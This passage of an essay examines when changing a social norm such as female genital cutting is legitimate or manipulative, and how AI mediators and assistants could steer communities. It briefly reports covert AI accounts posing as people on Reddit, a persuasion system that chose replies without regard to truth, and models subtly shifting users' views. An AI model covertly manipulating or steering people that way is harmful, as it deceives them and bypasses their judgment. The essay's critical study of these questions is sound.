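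### How a mediator's wording can steer a group

The clearest evidence of steering comes from *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026). In this study, 879 people in groups of three divided real money among charities, discussing each decision for five minutes. AI facilitators did not significantly increase agreement, which was already high without them, but they did change where some of the money went.

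The Global Fund for Women's share was 3.8 percentage points lower with a facilitator that mainly summarised the discussion than with no facilitator. It was 5.5 points lower with one that followed a list of principles for fixing common problems in discussions. Nobody had told either facilitator to disfavour that charity.

Parisi and colleagues think the facilitators made unusual proposals seem more reasonable by repeating them. This explanation is plausible but probably incomplete, because the facilitator that mainly summarised had the smaller effect. The researchers also did not plan the charity comparisons in advance, so other teams should test whether the shifts recur.

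Participants preferred having a facilitator and often said it made the discussion more inclusive, but the three people's shares of the conversation were about as unequal as before. The summarising facilitator wrote an average of 186 words per discussion, compared with 128 from all three people together.

People may also accept a mediator's wording because they think a machine is objective. MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025)* summarises an argument by Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg that this belief could have influenced how people judged the Habermas Machine. Its users knew that an algorithm had written the statements.

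An AI mediator could reasonably summarize the same opinions in different ways, and small differences in wording could matter a great deal to a village. The summary "We want to keep our traditions and protect our girls' health" might lead families to have a nurse do the cutting. "We want to stop cutting, but we worry about marriage" would lead more naturally to a joint declaration.

Human facilitators steer discussions too. Tostan's staff hoped that villages would give up cutting, but villagers could question a facilitator they knew or stop attending. An AI mediator's bias is harder to notice, and the same model might repeat it in hundreds of villages. Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem* argues that people should be able to challenge a summary and trace it back to what participants said. Organisers could also give the same opinions to several models and let the village compare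 the statements before adopting one.

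## When changing a norm is legitimate and when it is manipulative

A Tostan facilitator, an AI mediator that writes a slanted summary, and the secret accounts on Reddit all steer people. Most people would accept the facilitator and object to the accounts, even if both led a village to the same decision. That reaction mixes the question of whether the influence was manipulative, which depends on how it worked on each person, with the question of whether anyone was entitled to change the custom that way. The two are separate. A government, for example, can pass a law openly and honestly, manipulating nobody, without asking the people who must obey it.

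### Three accounts of manipulation

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as using information technology to influence another person's decisions covertly. *Online Manipulation* (2019), a longer article by the same authors, opens with journalists' discovery that Facebook let advertisers target teenagers at moments when they felt "worthless". A teenager who doesn't know why an advertisement appeared at that moment can't take the reason into account. The Reddit experiment fits this account well, since a program searched users' profiles to find what would appeal to them.

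But people can also manipulate openly. Suppose a grandmother tells her daughter-in-law every evening that an uncut girl will shame the family, and weeps at any objection. The daughter-in-law knows exactly what the grandmother is doing but still feels too guilty to refuse.

In *The Ethics of Influence* (2016), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls influence manipulative to the extent that it does not sufficiently engage people's capacity for reflection. The grandmother's influence would count as manipulative under this definition. Fake neighbours are harder to classify, because a parent who believes in them may reflect carefully on false evidence. Sunstein can reply that deceiving people shows no respect for their judgment, but then the deception is manipulative because it is disrespectful, not because the parent fails to reflect. Without the word "sufficiently", the definition would also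 count shouting to stop a child stepping in front of a car as manipulative.

The philosopher Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that manipulators try to give people faulty beliefs, desires or emotions. Iago manipulates Othello by making him jealous of a faithful wife. On this account, it is manipulative to frighten parents with an invented curse, but not with a real risk of bleeding, because then their fear fits the danger. Noggle judges what counts as faulty by the influencer's own standards, so someone who sincerely passes on a mistaken belief is not manipulating anyone.

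A campaigner could still manipulate a hesitant mother without giving her any faulty belief or emotion. Suppose he hears that a girl in the next village is bleeding after being cut, and secretly arranges for the mother to walk past the girl's house. The mother's beliefs are true and her fear is reasonable, but she might well feel used if she found out what he had done.

| Influence | Hidden? | Gets round reflection? | Meant to create a faulty belief, desire or emotion? |
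|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmother's open guilt-tripping | No | Yes | Only if she thinks the guilt undeserved |
| Arranging for a mother to see an injured girl | Yes | Partly | No |
| Fake neighbours who say they have stopped | Yes | Not necessarily | Yes |
| A true chart of neighbours' opinions | No | No | No |

Noggle's account is hard to apply to AI because it depends on what the influencer regards as a fault, and a language model may not regard anything as a fault. Some philosophers instead call influence manipulative when the influencer doesn't care whether it gives people good reasons. That definition fits the system Hackenburg and colleagues built, which picked the most persuasive of at least 12 replies without checking whether it was true. It also fits much ordinary advertising, so the definition may be too broad, or advertising may be worse than people think.

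### What can make a change legitimate

An influence can avoid manipulation on all these accounts and still be illegitimate. Philosophers and campaigners appeal to several further tests, which often conflict.

Sponsors should say who they are and what they want, so that people can discount their advice accordingly. In *Nudge* (2008), Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein borrow a weaker rule from the philosopher John Rawls, that a government should use only methods it would be willing to defend in public. A sponsor can easily believe it meets this rule if it never actually has to defend its methods.

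The sponsor should tell people the truth and leave them with an accurate overall impression. People should also be able to argue with the reasons they are given. Inventing a mother prevents this, because people can't question her the way the women of Malicounda could question their imam about what Islam requires.

People harmed by a custom should have a say in changing it, and people who disagree should be free to say so without losing their livelihood or their place in the community. When the people affected are too young to speak for themselves, someone else has to do it, which gives that person considerable power.

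A change that people can undo is easier to justify than one they can't. Cutting a girl is irreversible, but a family that leaves its daughter uncut can still change its mind next year, and she can choose for herself as an adult. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to cut. Reversibility alone doesn't settle the matter, because a girl who loses her chance to marry may lose it permanently.

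Few real campaigns would pass every test. Openness and truth are probably the most important, because people can't contest or reject an influence they don't know about.

### Why approval afterwards is weak evidence

Campaigners often point out that people are glad of a change once it has happened. How much this proves depends on whether they would have been glad anyway.

Suppose a programme is as likely to have harmed a village as to have helped it, and most villagers approve after 90% of helpful programmes and 30% of harmful ones. Their approval then raises the chance that this programme helped from 50% to 75% (0.9 ÷ 1.2). But a programme may also teach people to approve of what it did. If most villagers approve after 80% of harmful programmes, their approval raises the chance only to 53% (0.9 ÷ 1.7), so it is very weak evidence that the programme helped.

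The same problem affects women's approval of cutting. The Point's *FGM and Consent in The Gambia* (2026) argues that a girl who grows up hearing that cutting makes a woman respectable may be unable to tell her own choice from her upbringing. That seems right, but a woman who has spent eighteen months in Tostan's classes could have similar difficulty telling her own choice from what she was taught there. Anyone who dismisses the first woman's approval of cutting as conditioning needs a reason to trust the second woman's views.

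Approval is stronger evidence when people have heard the opposing case, know who tried to influence them and how, and can object safely. When the Reddit users learned how the researchers had influenced them, many were furious. Approval is also stronger evidence when it goes against what people once fought for. Many women of the Ngaitana generation in Meru defied a ban in order to be cut but later chose not to have their daughters cut. Neither the ban nor their upbringing easily explains that choice, though schooling might.

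### Hard cases

Supporters of repealing The Gambia's ban on female genital cutting say that families should be free to choose. The Point's article answers that cutting denies the girl a choice, since a child can't consent and her parents have no right to consent to harm on her behalf. This is a strong argument. A ban coerces parents, but it does so openly, and they can campaign against it or challenge it in court, as Gambians have done. It also keeps the girl's options open until she is an adult.

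The article also questions whether adult women can consent freely when those who refuse might lose their marriage prospects or the respect of their community. Taken far enough, that reasoning would cast doubt on most decisions a Gambian woman makes, including whom to marry, and the article adds that Gambian women do not lack agency. The case for protecting children doesn't depend on this argument, nor does it justify every way of enforcing a ban. Two of the three women convicted in 2023 were mothers, who had probably been cut themselves.

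Mackie approves of Tostan's decision to leave female genital cutting until late in its course, but a critic could say that an outside organisation hid its purpose until people trusted it. Whether this criticism is fair depends on what Tostan told the village at the start. If villagers knew that the course would cover cutting, leaving it until late was a choice about the order of teaching and did not deceive them.

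After the declaration, families who refuse to stop cutting face more pressure. Where a village committee fines families who break the agreement, the social pressure that once kept them cutting now discourages it. Some pressure is unavoidable, because families can't rely on a promise that others can break without consequence. It is also easier to defend because it protects a girl who had no part in the argument. But it should apply only to cutting, because fining a man for calling the declaration a mistake would suppress dissent.

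The Sudanese films stirred viewers' emotions, which is not a problem if the emotions fitted the facts. Viewers know that dramas are scripted, so the writers did not deceive them by deciding in advance that the grandfather would change his mind. The plot about marriage is more troubling. In it, the fictional family discovers that others have stopped cutting, which could mislead viewers who took this as news about their own area. Broadcasters could avoid this by giving the true local rate of cutting after the film.

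The chart in Riyadh is the easiest of these cases to defend because it gave the men an accurate figure for their own group and left them free to take the gift card. But the husbands learned what other husbands thought about women working without hearing from the women.

The Ethiopian message was also accurate, but it described an unusual community that a parent could easily have mistaken for a typical one. Sponsors can guard against such selective reporting by promising to publish the figure whatever it turns out to be. That promise has a drawback when the custom is harmful. In Afar, it would have meant telling parents that most men supported cutting. The researchers' silence there seems better than advertising that support, and it didn't mislead anyone who hadn't been promised the full results.

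The marriage game provides the best defence of covert AI accounts that pose as neighbours. If the accounts convinced everyone that half the families had stopped, all the families would stop, get 10 each instead of 8, and perhaps approve afterwards.

The operator, however, is taking a risk with other people's daughters. If the accounts convince only 30% of families, those families end up with 3 instead of 8. A deceived family gains 2 if the plan works and loses 5 if it fails, so the risk is worth taking only if the chance of success is above 71% (5 ÷ 7). Families in a pledge society also took a risk, but they could see who else had joined and decide whether it was worth it.

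### Change that seems to come from within

In their 2020 study of whom campaigns should target, Efferson and colleagues describe a conflict between accepting other cultures' traditions out of tolerance and intervening to uphold universal human rights. A policy maker who intervenes opposes the values of the people concerned. Spillover seems to ease the conflict, because outsiders have to interfere less. The researchers did not measure the effects of reduced interference, but they suggest it could increase the "perceived legitimacy" of the change and make people less likely to conclude that their culture is under attack.

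A change can be perceived as legitimate because people have been misled. If a policy maker quietly picks the first families to change and lets everyone believe the idea was local, the change seems more legitimate because she has hidden the fact that would make people doubt it. Efferson and colleagues write frankly of a policy maker recruiting social forces "to do her bidding". If perceived legitimacy were the only test, fake local accounts would be an excellent tool until somebody exposed them.

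Families who stop cutting because their neighbours have stopped may be yielding to the same pressure that used to make them cut. Their compliance is no better evidence that they agree with the new norm than it was that they agreed with the old one.

Local people sometimes take control of a campaign. When a committee of Chinese women took over the Natural Foot Society, the movement against footbinding became more Chinese in fact as well as in appearance. A change can also be more legitimate than it looks. Senegal's own parliament banned female genital cutting, but some villagers saw the ban as other ethnic groups forcing their ways on them. One way to tell whether a change is as legitimate as it looks is to ask whether people would still regard it as their own after learning who started it and who paid for it.

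### Why the people harmed need to be heard

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson gives a further reason to include those who bear the harm: others can't learn what is wrong without them. In *Social Movements, Experiments in Living, and Moral Progress* (2014), a study of how Britain came to abolish slavery, she argues that people with power over others tend to think the arrangement fair. More reflection doesn't cure this, because they keep reasoning from the same self-serving assumptions. They learn when the people they dominate challenge them in practice, for example by resisting or protesting. So Anderson judges moral change partly by how it happened, particularly whether it corrected the biases of those in power.

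The women of Malicounda fit this view well, since they had suffered the harm themselves and had to persuade their husbands and the village's leaders. The Riyadh chart fits it less well, because it changed what husbands did without requiring them to listen to their wives.

Meru is a harder case for Anderson's view because the girls who defied the ban were among the least powerful people in the district, yet they were demanding to be cut. Her view doesn't imply that every challenge from less powerful people is correct, and the authorities could still have learned from the girls that the ban had abolished the route to adulthood without replacing it. But her view gives less guidance when people who have been through a custom defend it, or when the next people it will harm are small children.

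Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues are more sceptical in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025). They treat norms as social technologies that communities develop to live together, not as truths to discover. In their theory, moral language is a form of sanction, and people who use it are claiming that a norm is exceptionally important and applies very widely.

Applied to cutting, this would mean that someone who says "mutilation" is putting pressure on people as well as describing an injury. That is a fair account of how the word works, but it doesn't tell us whether the pressure is justified. Footbinding also gave families a settled way of arranging their lives, but it harmed their daughters. Asking who was able to object, as Anderson does, makes that harm clearer than this account does.

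### Who decides what is harmful

The word "mutilation" is one subject of a dispute that broke out in late 2025. *Harms of the current global anti-FGM campaign* (Ahmadu, Bader and colleagues, 2025), a paper by 26 authors in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, argues that campaigners repeat a "standard tale" that hides how much these practices vary. It argues that the campaign, despite its concern for health and human rights, causes harm of its own, including racial profiling and damaged trust in health care. It also objects that Western countries condemn African customs while permitting comparable genital surgery at home. The lead author, the anthropologist Fuambai Ahmadu, has written about choosing to be initiated in Sierra Leone as an adult.

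According to The Elephant, other critics of zero tolerance call the campaign neocolonial and say that heavy enforcement drives cutting underground without ending it. Evidence from Senegal and Meru supports their point that cutting moves underground. But in Burkina Faso, enforcement probably sped up a decline that persuasion had begun, which is evidence against their broader claim.

Campaigners replied angrily. In *Are anti-FGM campaigns harmful*, Burrage (2026) accepts that people may question particular strategies, but calls opposing cutting a basic human-rights and medical duty. She also objects to treating estimates of deaths from cutting as exaggerated. In *Kathleen Stock on female genital mutilation* (Why Evolution Is True, 2025), the biologist Jerry Coyne wrote that the original essay seemed to whitewash the practice, and described a similar attack by the philosopher Kathleen Stock.

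AWRA Group's *Violence against girls is not a thought experiment* is the most useful of these replies, because it grants that the concerns about profiling, punitive child protection and lost trust are real. The group points out that survivors and activists have raised these concerns for decades, and objects that academics keep debating the subject without survivor-led organisations. Some discussions do reach beyond universities. For example, the essay's co-author Brian Earp talked with Zainab Nur of the group Hidden Voices UK for a podcast described in Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Rethinking the Ethics and Politics of the Global Campaign*.

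Both sides have a point, partly because they are answering different questions. If the police treat migrant families unfairly, the police should change their methods, but that doesn't justify letting anyone cut a five-year-old. Neither does Ahmadu's own initiation, because she was old enough to refuse. The charge of a double standard is harder to answer. It is inconsistent to forbid an adult African woman an operation that a European clinic sells, though governments could equally fix this by restricting the clinic.

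Medical credentials don't settle who should decide. Burrage appeals to the duties of doctors, but Birgitta Essén, who co-wrote the essay, is an obstetrician. Clinical studies can show how often cutting causes bleeding or difficult births, and neither tradition nor a vote can change the answer. Women who have been cut disagree about how much weight to give belonging or religious duty, which is a different kind of question. Gambian women are divided over whether the practice should stop, so neither campaigners nor defenders can claim to speak for all of them.

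An AI assistant can't stay out of this argument, because it has to call the practice something. A charity worker who says "mutilation" in one village and "cutting" in another can see how people react, but a model may use the same word with everyone who asks in a given language.

### What the law and the developers forbid

The European Union AI Act's ban on manipulation has applied since February 2025. Article 5 forbids AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, whether this is the aim or only the effect. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The article separately bans AI systems that distort behaviour in harmful ways by exploiting people's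 age, disability, or social or economic situation. The European Commission's guidelines exclude lawful persuasion, which is transparent and respects people's autonomy.

The Act's ban requires harm, so it would probably apply if covert accounts persuaded families in Europe to have their daughters cut. It might not apply if equally deceptive accounts persuaded families to stop, because that would reduce harm. The Act's separate duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system would be a better basis for objecting to accounts of the second kind. Neither rule protects a Gambian village from a campaign run entirely outside the EU.

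AI developers' rules apply wherever people use their models. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, includes a commitment not to allow their use for "targeted or scaled" manipulation or for undermining human autonomy. That should cover a large group of fake villagers, but the commitment doesn't define manipulation, so it is unclear whether it also covers the grandmother's kind of pressure or the selective use of true figures.

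OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, reports that these red lines are unchanged and quotes a warning that a model undermines human agency if it privately decides what a person really wants or "what future society should choose". The model may point out consequences that a user has overlooked, but it should not act as if the user has already made the decision it predicts. An assistant could therefore tell a father about the dangers of cutting and suggest that he reconsider, but it should not work towards ending the custom on its own initiative.

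This is more permissive than the first version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which listed "Don't try to change anyone's mind" among its default behaviours (Mowshowitz, *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, 2024). The new approach seems better for a parent with a false belief about childbirth, since politely leaving him with the mistake would not respect his judgment.

Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a default of following relevant social norms and defines human agency as people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Following local norms can conflict with supporting a person's agency, as it may when a Saudi woman asks how to tell her husband that she wants a job. Female genital cutting is an easier case, because OpenAI's rules on minimising harm should take priority.

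*OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the rules remain defaults that users and developers can change, and that OpenAI admits its models do not yet fully follow the rulebook. A charity could presumably instruct a model to argue against child marriage, as long as the model stayed honest.

Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, published in January 2026, relies more on character and judgment than on rules. It says Claude should never influence people by exploiting psychological weaknesses or bypassing their reason, and should be wary of promoting its own views. It also suggests a test close to the hidden-influence account. If Claude would be uncomfortable telling someone how it was influencing them, something has probably gone wrong. This test would catch an invented neighbour but would miss a leaning that Claude doesn't know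 it has.

### Shifts too slow for anyone to notice

Suppose an assistant gives honest, ordinary answers that lean slightly one way, and over several years those answers lead 1% of families to give up a custom. As in the earlier threshold example, some families who never consulted the assistant would then give it up too. Nobody could tell which families would otherwise have kept the custom, and an inspector who read every conversation might find nothing wrong.

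Article 5 could in principle cover slow change, because the Act's preamble mentions harms that accumulate over time. But someone would still have to identify a manipulative technique and show that it caused significant harm. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models (2025) goes further by asking the largest developers to assess the risk of manipulation aimed at large populations. It describes this manipulation as strategic distortion, so the code probably would not cover an accidental leaning.

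OpenAI's warning about models that decide what society should choose has a similar gap. GPT-4o moved people's views on feminism without being told to, and there is no sign that it was following a plan for society. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* assigns broader social disruption to a separate effort called AI resilience. In April 2025 the company also downgraded manipulation in the framework it uses to assess dangerous capabilities, so persuasion now gets less attention before release. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni told Fortune (2025) that this was a mistake, while another researcher replied that persuasion is hard to evaluate before a model is in use. Effects on norms are even harder to evaluate that early because norms may take years to move, but this is a reason to keep testing before release and to test afterwards as well.

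Anthropic's constitution comes closest to addressing this problem when it points out that Claude talks to so many people that nudging them towards its views, or making their views more alike, could affect society far more than one person doing the same. But Claude normally sees one conversation at a time, so it can't tell whether millions of its answers have changed a country's norms.

*AI constitutions are a tool to reduce societal scale risk* urges developers to write society-wide risks into AI models' constitutions. Better wording could reduce a model's leaning, but only measurement would show whether it had. Developers could ask each new model the same questions and publish how the answers change. That would still not measure what people think their neighbours do and expect, which is the belief that matters most for a social norm, and none of these rules clearly requires anyone to measure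 it.
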